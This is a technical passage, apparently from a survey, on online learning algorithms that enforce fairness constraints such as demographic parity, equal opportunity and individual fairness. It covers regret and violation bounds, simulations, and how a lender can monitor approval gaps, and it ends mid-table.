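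The framework is useful to a lender because its constraint applies to actual approvals. The lender chooses an action for each applicant directly, so the gap in approvals does not have to be convex in a classifier's parameters.

### Equal approval rates as a small signed budget

As in the section on sums over rounds, the fairness cost is 1{applicant in A} − γ for an approval and 0 for a rejection, where γ is group A's share of applicants. If γ is 0.3, approving someone from A adds 0.7 to the total and approving someone from B subtracts 0.3. When both groups have the same approval rate, these amounts cancel out on average. A second cost with the opposite sign limits favouritism towards B.

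The formula compares each group's average with the average for everyone. When the smaller of two groups makes up 30% of applicants, a tolerance of ε limits each total to 0.3εT, where T is the number of applicants, and lets the two groups' averages differ by up to ε/0.7. For ε = 0.02 and 10,000 applicants, the limit on each total is 60 and the averages can differ by up to about 0.029.

Since chance alone produces gaps of order 1/√T, the natural choice for ε is of that order or slightly more, which makes the fairness budget of order √T. A monetary budget may be far larger. If a lender can fund loans for 5% of 10,000 applicants, its budget is 500 loans, while √T is only 100. The algorithm has to stay within both budgets.

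### Learning one weight per constraint

The best fair rule has a simple form. For the right weights λ*, it picks for each applicant the action with the largest expected reward minus λ* times expected cost. The lender can therefore learn one number per constraint instead of the full distribution of applicants. If q is the budget per round, the weights λ* minimise

average over applicants of max over actions [reward − λ × (cost − q)].

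Following the slope of this function downhill gives the familiar update of λ. The algorithm works as follows, with step size μ and a safety margin b:

1. Estimate each action's reward and costs for this applicant, with an error margin for each estimate.
2. Make the estimates optimistic by adding the error margin to the reward and subtracting it from the costs.
3. Choose the action with the largest optimistic reward minus λ × optimistic cost.
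4. Observe the reward and costs of that action.
5. Update λ ← max(0, λ + μ × (optimistic cost − (q − b))) for each constraint, then update the estimates.

Suppose a repaid loan earns 1, a default earns 0 and a rejection earns 0.5. The weight against favouring A is 0.1 and the weight against favouring B is zero.

| | Applicant from A | Applicant from B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of repayment | 0.52 | 0.45 |
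| With an error margin of 0.04 added | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| λ × cost of approval | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Value of approving | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Decision (rejecting is worth 0.50) | reject | approve |

This amounts to a threshold of 0.57 for A and 0.47 for B on the optimistic chance of repayment. It is the same two-threshold rule as in the section on accuracy, except that the lender learns the thresholds as it goes.

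The optimism in step 2 makes the lender explore. If it has rarely approved people with a certain income and credit history, its error margin for them is wide, so it approves some and learns whether they repay. The safety margin b makes the lender aim for a stricter budget than the real one, which leaves room for bad luck and estimation errors.

### Why earlier methods needed a budget of T^(3/4)

The difficulty lies in choosing μ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Chzhen and colleagues prove that

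- total costs exceed the stricter budget by at most (1 + ‖λ*‖)/μ + √T
- regret is at most ‖λ*‖ × (bT + √T) + μT,

where ‖λ*‖ is the length of the vector of optimal weights. A step size of about ‖λ*‖/√T suits both bounds, but the lender doesn't know λ* in advance. If ‖λ*‖ is 4 and T is 10,000, for example, μ = 0.01 gives a bound of 600 on the excess cost, while μ = 0.04 gives 225.

A lender who sets μ = 1/√T regardless of the problem needs a total safety margin of order ‖λ*‖√T. In the worst case, ‖λ*‖ is about 1/q, so the margin is about √T/q. This must be smaller than the total budget, qT, so q must be at least T^(−1/4) and the total budget at least T^(3/4).

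The method in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2015) has this limit. It uses √T rounds to estimate a bound on the weights and requires a budget above T^(3/4) times the number of features. For a million applicants, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, or 0.032 per applicant, compared with 0.001 per applicant for a budget of √T.

Li and Stoltz reached √T in *Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model* (2022), but only for a finite number of contexts. Their safety margin includes a term of order √T multiplied by the number of contexts. A lender that sorts applicants into 20 income bands, 20 credit bands and two groups has 800 contexts, and 800√T is larger than T, the number of applicants, until T reaches 640,000.

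### Restarting with a larger step

Chzhen and colleagues avoid estimating λ* by starting with a step size of 1/√T and doubling it as needed. The learner sets λ to zero and runs the algorithm until the costs since λ was last set to zero exceed the stricter budget by more than a limit M, which is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. It then doubles the step size and resets λ to zero.

If the step size is too small, costs build up before λ adjusts, which triggers a restart. Once the step size reaches ‖λ*‖/√T, the costs stay within the limit with high probability and the restarts end. If ‖λ*‖ is 4, the learner tries at most three step sizes.

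The restarts also let the learner set the safety margin without knowing λ*. Each step size adds at most about M of excess, and the learner tries at most about 1 + log₂T step sizes. A total margin of M × (1 + log₂T), plus a small correction for the round that triggers each restart, therefore covers the whole run.

### The guarantee and its price

The theorem states that, with high probability, every total cost stays within its original budget and regret is of order

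(1 + ‖λ*‖) × √T,

up to logarithms. The budget per round must be at least 2b, with b of order 1/√T up to logarithms, and some rule must meet a budget of q − 2b. For demographic parity, rejecting everyone does. The learner must also be able to estimate rewards and costs well enough that its error margins add up to order √T. Linear and logistic models satisfy this condition.

The factor ‖λ*‖ depends on how much reward the lender would gain from a looser budget, and it is zero if the budget does not restrict the lender. In the two-group example from the section on accuracy, loosening exact parity raised the reward by 0.028 per unit of gap. This is 0.11 in the units used here, so 1 + ‖λ*‖ is at most 1.11. It is 2 in the example where the lender knew exactly who would repay. Earlier bounds instead used the best rule's average reward divided by q, which is about 59 in the two-group example if q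 is 0.01.

Bounds that depend on slack are also weak for parity, because the slack cannot exceed the tolerance. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) surveys such bounds for contexts that an adversary may choose. Guo and Liu (2024) obtained regret and violation of order √T/ρ² with slack ρ, or T^(3/4) without slack. For ρ = 0.01 and a million applicants, √T/ρ² is ten million, ten times the number of applicants, and T^(3/4) is about 31,600. The 2026 paper addresses what it describes as the open question of whether an efficient algorithm for general contextual bandits can achieve order √T for both regret and violation without slack.

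Chzhen and colleagues also sketch an argument that (1 + ‖λ*‖)√T is the best possible order when the budget is strict:

1. If a lender repeats one fixed rule, chance pushes its total cost above the expected total by slightly more than order √T at times. To stay within budget, it must aim below the budget by at least order 1/√T per round.
2. The stricter target reduces the reward by at least ‖λ*‖ times that margin in each round, or order ‖λ*‖√T in total.
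3. Random variation in the rewards adds another √T.

This is not a full proof. It assumes that every action has random costs, so it does not cover problems with a zero-cost action, such as a lender's rejection of an applicant. The first step also does not cover a learner that corrects its total as it goes. If the lender may exceed the budget by order √T, the factor ‖λ*‖ can disappear. Chzhen and colleagues prove this for a different method when there are finitely many contexts, but could not prove it for the algorithm above.

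### Two limits for a lender

The algorithm needs each applicant's group before it decides, because the penalty for an approval depends on the group. A lender that is not allowed to use this information cannot run it. The learner in the 2021 paper by Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz could decide without seeing the group, but it faced the harder trade-offs described earlier.

The constants are also very large. With two fairness constraints, a million applicants and 95% confidence, the prescribed margin b is at least 10 per round, although no cost can exceed 1. For two equal groups and a tolerance of 0.05, the theorem's condition on the budget holds only after about six trillion applicants. Chzhen and colleagues note that they aimed for readable bounds and that the constants are much larger than necessary.

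### A simulation with court appearances

To test the algorithm, Chzhen and colleagues simulated a programme that helps people attend court, based on code by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues (2021). For each person, the learner chooses a ride, a transit voucher or no help, and the reward is 1 if the person appears in court. The two groups are the same size, but help raises attendance more in one, so a learner without a fairness constraint would favour that group.

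Each of the 100 runs had 10,000 people. At most 5% could get a ride and 20% a voucher, and the fairness tolerance was almost zero. The learner was given all costs and had to estimate only how help affected attendance. In the table, the imbalance is the difference between groups in the number of people helped, averaged over rides and vouchers.

| Method | Appeared in court | Rides | Vouchers | Imbalance |
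|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.01 | 46.5% | 5.2% | 19.8% | 6 |
| Step size 0.02 | 46.1% | 4.9% | 19.7% | 4 |
| Step size 0.04 | 45.7% | 4.8% | 19.6% | 4 |
| Step size 0.1 | 45.0% | 4.7% | 19.6% | 3 |
| Restarts | 45.8% | 5.0% | 19.7% | 5 |
| Optimal λ, never updated | 44.0% | 5.0% | 10.6% | 411 |

The smallest step size exceeded the ride budget. The version with restarts typically raised its step size from 0.01 to 0.02 and then to 0.04, and stayed just within both budgets. A fixed step size of 0.02 did slightly better, but choosing it would require information that isn't available in advance.

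Under the best fair rule, 46.9% of people would have appeared in court, or 107 more people per run than under the version with restarts. Loosening the fairness tolerance to 0.025 would raise that total by only 43. At this horizon, then, having to learn the rule reduced appearances by more than the stricter fairness requirement did.

A lottery that ignored group membership and handed out the same numbers of rides and vouchers would have an average imbalance of about 27, compared with 5 for the algorithm. The algorithm does better because it adjusts λ in response to the running total, a kind of correction that the lower-bound sketch leaves out. The learner in the last row of the table started with the optimal weights, but its attendance estimates were imperfect and nothing corrected the resulting imbalance.

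These results come from a tuned version of the algorithm. With the limit M from the theorem, the algorithm never restarted, so Chzhen and colleagues used a much smaller value. They also chose the safety margin and the width of the error margins after trying several values. They applied the safety margin only to rides and vouchers, not to the fairness totals, because they wanted to measure how far those totals would exceed their limit.

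### Indivisible decisions in random order

*Online Decision Making with Fairness over Time* (Chen, Günlük and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that sees the reward and fairness impact of every option before it decides. For example, the platform might assign each incoming task to one worker and try to keep average workloads within a set range of each other. Tasks cannot be split, so the set of options is not convex.

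The algorithm keeps a weight for each of m dimensions of fairness, such as each worker's workload. In each round, it chooses the option with the largest reward minus weight × fairness impact, then adjusts the weights according to how far the result was from the fairness goal. When options are indivisible, the algorithm loses nothing in this choice by picking a single option, because the objective is linear and no random mixture can score higher than the best single option. The benchmark may use mixtures.

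The two guarantees need different assumptions:

- **Violation** is of order √(mT) for any order of arrivals, even one chosen by an adversary.
- **Regret** is of order √(m log m) × √T on average if the rounds arrive in random order.

For ten workers and 10,000 rounds, these are about 320 and 480, ignoring constants. Random order is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one population, because an adversary may choose the cases as long as their order is random.

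The violation bound requires that, in every round, some mixture of options satisfies the fairness goal with slack and without giving up too much reward. The slack keeps the Lagrange multipliers bounded, which limits the violation by the λ/μ argument. The bound on the multipliers is inversely proportional to the slack, so halving the tolerance for demographic parity can double the violation bound.

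Chen and colleagues also allow the population to follow a pattern. If weekdays and weekends bring different cases, but the order is random within each type of day, regret is still of order √T for a fixed m, up to logarithms. If the first half of the run differs from the second, the extra term in their regret bound grows faster than T, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which uses such a run.

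A lender could use this method for yes/no approvals, with each applicant's expected profit as the reward. The lender would first need reliable repayment estimates, because the method does not explore to improve them.

### Similar chances for similar applicants

The requirement in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, from November 2026, applies to each decision and not to a sum over rounds. In every round, the approval probabilities p must satisfy

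|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for all possible applicants x and x′. This is called a Lipschitz condition. If L is 2, two applicants who are 0.1 apart on the chosen scale can have approval chances that differ by at most 0.2. The algorithms satisfy the condition exactly in every round, so no violation accumulates and they need no dual variable.

Neither kind of fairness implies the other. A rule with gradually changing approval probabilities can approve far more people from A than from B if the two groups' incomes differ. A lender with separate thresholds for the two groups can satisfy demographic parity while treating two people with the same chance of repayment differently.

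Without the Lipschitz condition, the best rule jumps from rejection to approval at the break-even boundary. The condition makes this change gradual, over a zone that extends at most 1/L from the boundary on either side. Roughly 1/L of applicants are in this zone, and a wrong decision there adds a loss of at most order 1/L. The benchmark loss per applicant is therefore of order 1/L² once L is large enough, so doubling L cuts it to about a quarter.

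The condition also slows learning, adding regret of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when there are d ≥ 4 features, as the section on accuracy noted. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this added regret in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. To place the transition well, even a lender that knew every applicant's chance of repayment would have to learn how many applicants lie on each side of the boundary at every point along it.

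Regret can grow more slowly when the population is simpler. In simulations with four features and symmetric populations, it grew roughly like √T. In a design where the best approval probability varied along the boundary, it grew like T^0.65, close to the theoretical T^(2/3).

In tests on real data, the algorithm used three features derived from the original ones and ran for 32,768 rounds. Raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% on Adult and from 54.0% to 57.5% on an employment dataset. The Adult figures are modest, since a learner that made its first 1,244 decisions by coin flip, as the algorithm does, and then predicted the lower income for everyone would score about 74%.

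## Learning when labels or fairness judgments are missing

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among creditworthy people, but a lender never learns which of the people it rejected were creditworthy.

### How missing labels hide a gap

The lender from the first section has 100 applicants from each group, of whom 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. It approves 40 creditworthy applicants from A and 40 applicants at random from B, of whom 12 on average would repay. The measured gap depends on how the lender counts creditworthy applicants.

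| Creditworthy applicants counted | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 40 of 60 (67%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 0.27 |
| Only those the lender approved | 40 of 40 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 |
| Approved, plus an estimate for the rejected | 40 of 100 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 0 |

The gap in the second row is zero for every lender because the lender has approved everyone whose label it knows. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this and show that two other label-based fairness measures can also be misleading when a lender computes them only on approved applicants.

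In the third row, the lender assumes that rejected applicants would repay as often as approved ones from the same group. All 40 approved people in A repaid, so the lender assumes that all 60 rejected people would have repaid too. Under this assumption, the measured rate always equals the group's approval rate, so the lender is measuring demographic parity.

In either case, a primal-dual method's measured g_t would be zero in every round, so λ would never rise and the method would do nothing to reduce the true gap.

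### Approving everyone at the start

*Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that collects the missing labels while staying fair. Applicants arrive one at a time from a stable population. In every round, the lender's current rule must keep the gap in approval rates between groups, measured over the whole population, within a tolerance. The main analysis compares approval rates among people who would default, but the results also hold for equal opportunity and demographic parity.

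The requirement is much less strict when the gap is measured over the population than under the earlier every-round constraint, which almost any single approval violated. For example, a rule that would approve 44% of each group satisfies demographic parity in every round, no matter who applies.

The lender must be fair from the first round, before it knows anything about the population, so the algorithm starts with a rule that is certain to have no gap.

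1. Approve the first n applicants, whoever they are, and record who repays.
2. Use these n labels to estimate the gap of every candidate rule. Keep the rules whose estimated gap is within the tolerance plus a sampling error of order 1/√n.
3. For all later applicants, run a contextual bandit algorithm that chooses only among the remaining rules. With a small probability it decides at random, so that it keeps collecting labels on all kinds of applicants.

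The candidates are classifiers and random mixtures of two classifiers. Larger mixtures are unnecessary because there is only one fairness constraint.

Step 3 needs an adjustment because a bandit algorithm must observe the result of each decision it makes, but the lender learns which decision was correct only if it approves the loan. The lender can give every decision an observable score by assigning 0.5 to a rejection, 1 to a repaid loan and 0 to a default. The scores for approving and rejecting the same applicant then differ by 0.5, while the number of mistakes differs by 1, so the regret in mistakes is twice the bandit algorithm's regret.

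The choice of n sets the trade-off between regret and fairness. For a million applicants, leaving out constants and logarithms, it looks like this:

| Applicants approved at the start | Regret | Extra gap above the benchmark's tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (T^(1/2)) | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 (T^(2/3)) | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 63,000 (T^(4/5)) | 63,000 | 0.004 |

In general, the algorithm has regret of order T^(2c) and an extra gap of order T^(−c), for any c between 1/4 and 1/2. The start is expensive for a lender: if 39% of applicants would repay, as in an earlier example, the first 1,000 approvals include about 610 defaults.

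Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off, up to constant and logarithmic factors. They construct two populations so similar that a learner needs about 1/s² applicants to tell them apart, where s is the extra gap the learner is allowed. Until then, it has to use a cautious rule that is fair in both, and it loses a constant amount per applicant. With s = 0.01, this phase lasts about 10,000 applicants.

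A simpler method approves everyone for T^(2/3) rounds and then always uses the best fair rule it has found. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) and its extra gap is of order T^(−1/3). This combination is one of the optimal trade-offs, so the bandit phase improves the rates only for a lender that accepts a larger gap in exchange for less regret.

An extra gap of 0.032 in every round adds up to about 32,000 over a million rounds, which is of order T^(3/4). The first row of the table therefore has the same rates as the basic method of Mahdavi and colleagues when violation is summed over all rounds, but it also limits the gap in each round.

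The algorithm also needs to learn immediately whether an approved applicant repays. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) allows labels to arrive late in a related problem, where the learner chooses online among existing classifiers, language models or human labellers.

### Bounding the true gap with a label predictor

Valdrighi and colleagues study a population that changes in response to the lender's decisions. For example, borrowers' credit scores rise after they repay and fall after they default. The fairness gap must stay within a tolerance at every step, so gaps in opposite directions at different steps cannot cancel.

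Their lender trains a predictor on approved applicants and uses it to fill in the labels of rejected ones. For equal opportunity, the resulting error in each group depends on

bias = rejection rate × (predicted − true repayment rate among the rejected) / share of the group counted as creditworthy.

The measured approval rate among creditworthy people is the true rate multiplied by 1 − bias. In the third row of the first table, the lender rejects 60% of group A and predicts that all of those applicants would repay, when only a third would. It counts everyone in the group as creditworthy, so the bias is 0.6 × (1 − 1/3)/1 = 0.4. The true rate of 67% is therefore measured as 40%.

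The true gap is therefore at most the measured gap plus the sizes of the two groups' biases. To guarantee a true gap of at most ω, Valdrighi and colleagues use a slightly stricter condition, which requires the measured gap and the sum of the biases each to be at most (1 − v) × ω/2, where v is the larger bias.

This requires a very accurate predictor. Suppose ω is 0.05, the lender rejects 60% of each group, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B are creditworthy. The predicted repayment rate among rejected applicants must then be within about 0.8 percentage points of the true rate in each group. If the lender rejected only 20% of each group, the prediction could be off by up to about 2.5 points.

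The lender cannot measure this error directly, because it has no labels for the people it rejected. It can estimate the error by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If a rule approves 10% of one type of applicant and 90% of another, each approved applicant of the first type counts as nine rejected applicants, and each of the second type counts as one ninth of a rejected applicant.

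The uncertainty in this estimate shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of approved applicants, and grows with the size of the weights. If the lender never approves a certain type of applicant, the data include no approved applicants of that type to give more weight to. The theorem therefore assumes that every type of applicant the lender might reject had some chance of approval under an earlier rule.

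The stated error bound has an unspecified constant and limits only how far the predictor overestimates repayment. Underestimates also distort the measured gap, so a lender would need a similar bound on them.

Valdrighi and colleagues' SELLF algorithm trains the lending rule by reinforcement learning with two penalties. The first applies when the measured gap exceeds ω/2. The second grows with the squared weights and encourages the lender to approve some people it would otherwise reject. These approvals make the predictor more reliable.

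In the lending simulation, a repaid loan earned 0.2 and a default cost 0.8. The tolerance was 0.05, and each method started with a balance of 1,000.

| Method | True equal-opportunity gap | Balance after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness requirement | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR, approved applicants' labels | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| FOCOPS, approved applicants' labels | 0.41 | 1,627 |
| ELBERT, approved applicants' labels | 0.30 | 1,630 |
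| POCAR, all labels | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, never approving people with a low approval score | 0.05 | 1,326 |

The methods in rows two to four have fairness requirements, but their measured gap is always zero, so they mostly behave like PPO. SELLF stayed within the tolerance and earned 246, about 60% less than PPO's 625. It also earned more than POCAR with all labels, so that POCAR result is not the most a fully informed lender could earn. The experiment does not test the other methods with a label predictor of their own.

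The last row deliberately breaks the theorem's assumption, because some applicants have no chance of approval. The gap still met the tolerance.

In a simulation of bail decisions, the gap between groups in how often decisions were correct was 0.05 with SELLF and 0.02 with the variant in the last row. In a school admissions simulation with the same tolerance, no method got the gap below 0.12. That gap was in the share of each group able to pass an exam, which admissions decisions change only slowly.

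### An auditor who names one pair

Individual fairness, as in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, relies on an agreed measure of how similar two applicants are. Often nobody can write down such a measure, but a person reviewing the decisions may still recognise unfair treatment.

In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020, revised 2022), Bechavod, Jung and Wu design an algorithm for this kind of feedback. In each round, k applicants arrive, the lender assigns each a probability of approval, and an auditor reviews the probabilities. If any two applicants' probabilities differ by more than the auditor considers justified, plus a tolerance, the auditor names one such pair. The lender does not learn how large the violation is or whether there are others.

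The algorithm turns each complaint into extra training data. Suppose the auditor names two applicants with approval probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4.

1. The lender adds C fake copies of the first applicant to the batch and labels them as defaults.
2. It adds C fake copies of the second applicant and labels them as repaid.
3. An ordinary online classification algorithm updates on the enlarged batch.

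If the auditor names nobody, the lender adds C copies of an arbitrary applicant with each label. These copies add the same total loss to every rule, so they don't affect the comparison between rules.

With C = 20, the fake copies in the example have an expected loss of 20 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6 = 28. If both applicants had the same chance, the loss would be 20, whatever that chance was. The classification algorithm therefore reduces its loss by treating the two applicants more alike, even though it has no fairness requirement of its own.

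### The error in the proof

The benchmark is the best fixed rule that stays within the tolerance in every round. The auditor objects only to differences that exceed the tolerance by a margin m. Therefore, whenever the auditor objects, the fake copies add at least Cm more to the learner's loss than to the benchmark's.

The learner can make at most k fewer mistakes than the benchmark on the k real applicants, so if C is at least (k + 1)/m, every round with an objection adds at least 1 to the regret on the enlarged batches. For ten applicants and m = 0.1, this threshold is 110. Ordinary algorithms keep this regret at order √T, and the conclusion of the original proof was that the number of violations must also be of order √T.

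This conclusion doesn't account for the rounds without objections, in which the learner can do better than the benchmark because its current rule only has to treat that day's applicants fairly, while the benchmark has to be fair in every round. If the learner makes one fewer mistake than the benchmark in each of 5,000 rounds without objections, it could have 5,000 rounds with objections, each adding 1 to the regret, and still have no regret overall.

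The 2022 revision corrects the theorem by adding a term for these gains. It then assumes that the learner does not beat the benchmark over the rounds without objections, which restores the √T rates. Bechavod, Jung and Wu consider this plausible when batches of applicants are similar, but it may not hold for a lender whose applicants change from day to day.

*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) gives a rate of T^(7/9) over T rounds for both the regret and the fairness violations of the 2020 method. Ignoring constants, that is about 46,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 at a rate of √T.

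### Combining several auditors

Because a single auditor may be biased, Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, use a panel and count a violation when at least a set share of its members object to the same pair. The share can be set low enough that one objection is sufficient, or as high as 100%, so that every member must object.

Bechavod allows any monotone voting rule, which is one where an additional objection can never cancel a violation. For example, a panel of five could report a violation if its chair objects or if at least four members do. A rule that reports a violation only when exactly one member objects is not monotone.

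For any pair of applicants, a panel with a monotone rule behaves like a single auditor. Suppose five auditors would accept differences in approval probability of up to 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 between two applicants. Under majority rule, the panel reports a violation once the difference exceeds 0.20, because the third auditor then objects. The decisive auditor may be different for another pair, but an algorithm designed for one auditor can still use the panel's reports.

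Each member of a panel usually has to do more work than a single auditor would. A single auditor can stop after finding one unfair pair, but under majority rule, panel members have to report every pair they object to. If they each reported only one, they could all name different pairs and miss one that most of them consider unfair.

### Two versions with different rates

The March 2024 preprint of *Monotone Individual Fairness* and the version published later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning give different bounds. The last column is for a million rounds and leaves out constants.

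| Labels | Source of the bound | Regret | Rounds with violations | Regret and violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Preprint | √T | T^(3/4) | 1,000 and 32,000 |
| All | Published version | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | 32,000 and 32,000 |
| Approved only | Preprint | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) | 10,000 and 100,000 |
| Approved only | Published version | T^(5/6) | T^(5/6) | 100,000 and 100,000 |

Bechavod's preprint also lets the lender trade regret against fairness violations. When the lender sees all labels, regret is of order T^(1/2+2b) and violations are of order T^(3/4−b), for any b between 0 and 1/4. Both are of order T^(2/3) at b = 1/12, while at b = 1/4 violations fall to order √T but regret is linear. When the lender sees labels only for approved applicants, regret is of order T^(2/3+2b) and violations are of order T^(5/6−b), for any b between 0 and 1/6. The published theorems include neither trade-off.

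Both versions drop the fake applicants and add λ times the unfairness directly to the loss. The published version fixes λ at T^(1/4). The scale of the loss grows with λ, so regret is of order λ√T. The learner can outperform the benchmark by at most order T in total, and each violation adds an amount proportional to λ to its loss, so violations are of order T/λ. With λ = T^(1/4), regret and violations are both of order T^(3/4).

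The preprint instead adjusts λ during the run, much as Mahdavi and colleagues do, and states the same two rates as those of their basic method. But its update for λ uses the exact approval probabilities, which the learner can only estimate, so the published rates are the better choice for a lender who wants a guarantee.

The learner has to estimate these probabilities because its algorithm only produces random draws of a classifier. A single draw does not show whether the overall rule is fair. For example, two identical applicants might each have a 50% chance of approval even if every classifier approves exactly one of them. The learner therefore draws many classifiers in each round and shows the auditor their average.

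Each draw requires fitting a classifier to the past data. With ten applicants per round, a million rounds, m = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the published proof uses about 127,000 draws per round. This is fewer than the million that earlier methods needed, but still far too many for most lenders.

When the lender sees labels only for approved applicants, it also has to estimate its own mistakes, which worsens both rates. The published rate of T^(5/6) is still better than the T^(41/45) that Bechavod quotes for Bechavod and Roth's method. After a million rounds, T^(41/45) is about 293,000.

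Nobody has shown that these rates are the best possible. A rule that gives everyone the same chance of a positive prediction never violates individual fairness, but its regret can be linear. Bechavod leaves open how many violations a learner must accept to achieve sublinear regret.

### Counting violations instead of adding them up

These bounds limit the number of rounds with a violation, while the bounds in earlier sections limit the total size of the violations. A lender that exceeds the limit by 0.001 in each of 10,000 rounds has a hard violation of only 10 but a count of 10,000. One that exceeds it by 0.5 in a single round has a hard violation of 0.5 and a count of 1. A round counts once even if the lender treats several pairs unfairly in it.

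Like the 0/1 loss, the count is not convex, and the learner cannot use its slope to work out how to improve. The count jumps when a difference in approval probability crosses the auditor's limit.

The learner also gets less information than in the earlier sections, where it saw the whole constraint function g_t after each round and could check any other rule against it. Here the auditor judges only the rule in use. After the auditor objects to approval probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the lender still does not know whether 0.7 and 0.4 would have been acceptable.

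The algorithms therefore work with the difference in approval probability between the two people the auditor named. This difference is linear in the probabilities of using each classifier, so standard methods can reduce it. Because of the margin m, a bound on the total size of the violations also bounds their number. If every objection means that the rule exceeded the benchmark's limit by at least m, a total excess of V allows at most V/m objections. With m = 0.1, a total excess of 1,000 allows at most 10,000 objections. The benchmark has to meet a slightly stricter limit than the auditor enforces because, without a margin, a small total could include any number of tiny violations.

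## Testing the classifier and reading the results

A lender has to measure accuracy and unfairness during the run, because it cannot tell from the proven bounds whether its classifier is working. Many of the bounds exceed the largest possible violation until the run is very long, and most depend on assumptions about the applicants that the lender cannot check.

### What to record

In each round, the lender should save the loss, the number of applicants and approvals in each group, each group's mean score, and λ. It can then calculate the signed violation, the hard violation and the pooled gap at any date. It should keep the records from every round, because two runs with very different histories can end with the same total.

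Comparing a total at two dates shows how fast it grows. Suppose the hard violation is 50 after 2,500 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, it will be about 100 if it grows like √T and about 200 if it grows in proportion to T. To compute regret, the lender also needs a benchmark, which it can get by refitting the best fixed fair rule to all past cases, say once a month.

| What the curves look like | Likely cause |
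|---|---|
| λ rises in a straight line and the gap does not shrink | no available rule meets the constraint |
| λ and the gap swing back and forth without settling | badly set step size |
| signed violation is flat, hard violation keeps rising | rounds cancel each other |
| average daily gap is near zero, pooled gap is not | the mix of applicants changes from day to day |
| every gap is near zero, and so is one of the two decisions | the classifier treats almost everyone alike |

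λ normally rises while the classifier learns and then levels off, as it did at 0.028 in the two-group example. Suppose instead that the lender can only mix rules from a fixed list, and every rule on the list favours group A by at least 0.03. With μ = 0.01, λ rises by at least 0.0003 per round and reaches 3 or more after 10,000 rounds. A larger μ only makes the line steeper, so the lender has to add a fairer rule or relax the limit. If the gap is shrinking while λ rises, though, the step size is probably just small. With the exponential-weight algorithms, the running total Q is easier to read than λ.

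Swings usually mean that μ or α is too large, but they can also come from the applicants, for instance if weekdays and weekends bring different people. Halving μ helps to tell these causes apart, because a weekly cycle in the applicants will still last a week. The signed total can hide swings, as it did in the two-group example with μ = 0.5.

The third pattern appeared when Du and colleagues ran LoTFair on a week of hourly data from the Californian electricity market. The gap in single hours was much larger than under a method with an hourly limit, but the signed total still grew sublinearly because the favoured group kept changing. A hard total of yes/no decisions rises by chance alone, by about 0.085 a day in the earlier fair lottery with 100 applicants a day. Only a rise faster than chance would produce is evidence of unfair treatment.

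### LoTFair on the Adult data

Du and colleagues tested LoTFair's logistic classifier on the Adult data for 300 rounds, with women and men as the two groups. They kept α constant and decreased μ during the run.

They compared it with ordinary gradient descent without a fairness constraint, and with the method with a limit of 0.04 on each round's gap. A lender could not run the second, because it fits the classifier to the labels of the people it is judging.

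LoTFair's signed violation eventually oscillated around a total of about 3, which is 0.01 per round. Its loss was close to that of the per-round method, and its regret oscillated around zero, which is a good result against a benchmark that has the labels in advance. The theorem uses a benchmark with a gap of exactly zero, but Du and colleagues could not compute it, so they used the rule with the 0.04 limit. That rule's loss is never higher than the zero-gap rule's, so the substitution does not understate LoTFair's regret.

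The swings in the total grew larger and more frequent over the run, which Du and colleagues attribute to the shrinking μ. The larger swings make sense because a smaller μ makes λ respond more slowly. To move λ by 0.01, the gaps must add up to 1 when μ is 0.01, but to 5 when μ is 0.002. The rising frequency is harder to explain, given this slower response.

The test supports the claim that LoTFair controls the signed total, even with a logistic classifier, which its theorems don't cover. It gives less evidence about how the classifier treated people, because Du and colleagues report neither the hard total nor the gap in yes/no decisions.

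### Counting parity from the start of a stream

Another line of research studies data streams, in which a program must process each case once, on arrival. In *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021) measure the pooled gap from earlier sections, which they call cumulative statistical parity. It is the difference between groups' approval rates, calculated over all applicants since the stream began. They also define a cumulative version of equal opportunity.

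The FABBOO algorithm combines the votes of 20 decision trees and adjusts the threshold for the protected group. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 women who have applied so far were approved, a rate of 35%, while the approval rate for men is 40%.

1. FABBOO calculates how many more women it should have approved, which is 1,000 × 0.40 − 350 = 50.
2. It looks through a window of recent cases for women it wrongly rejected, and ranks them by score.
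3. It sets the threshold for women at the score of the 50th woman on this list.

The threshold depends on the accumulated shortfall, so it serves much the same purpose as λ, but without a proven bound. FABBOO adjusts the threshold for only one group and cannot correct the gap if it reverses. It also gives the rarer class extra weight in training, because a classifier that nearly always predicts the common class can look fair.

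Iosifidis and colleagues tested the classifier on nine datasets, each with between 5,278 and 311,367 cases. Each method predicted the label of each case before learning from the true label. The table gives averages across the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases, so a classifier that gives every case the same label scores 50%.

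| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cumulative gap |
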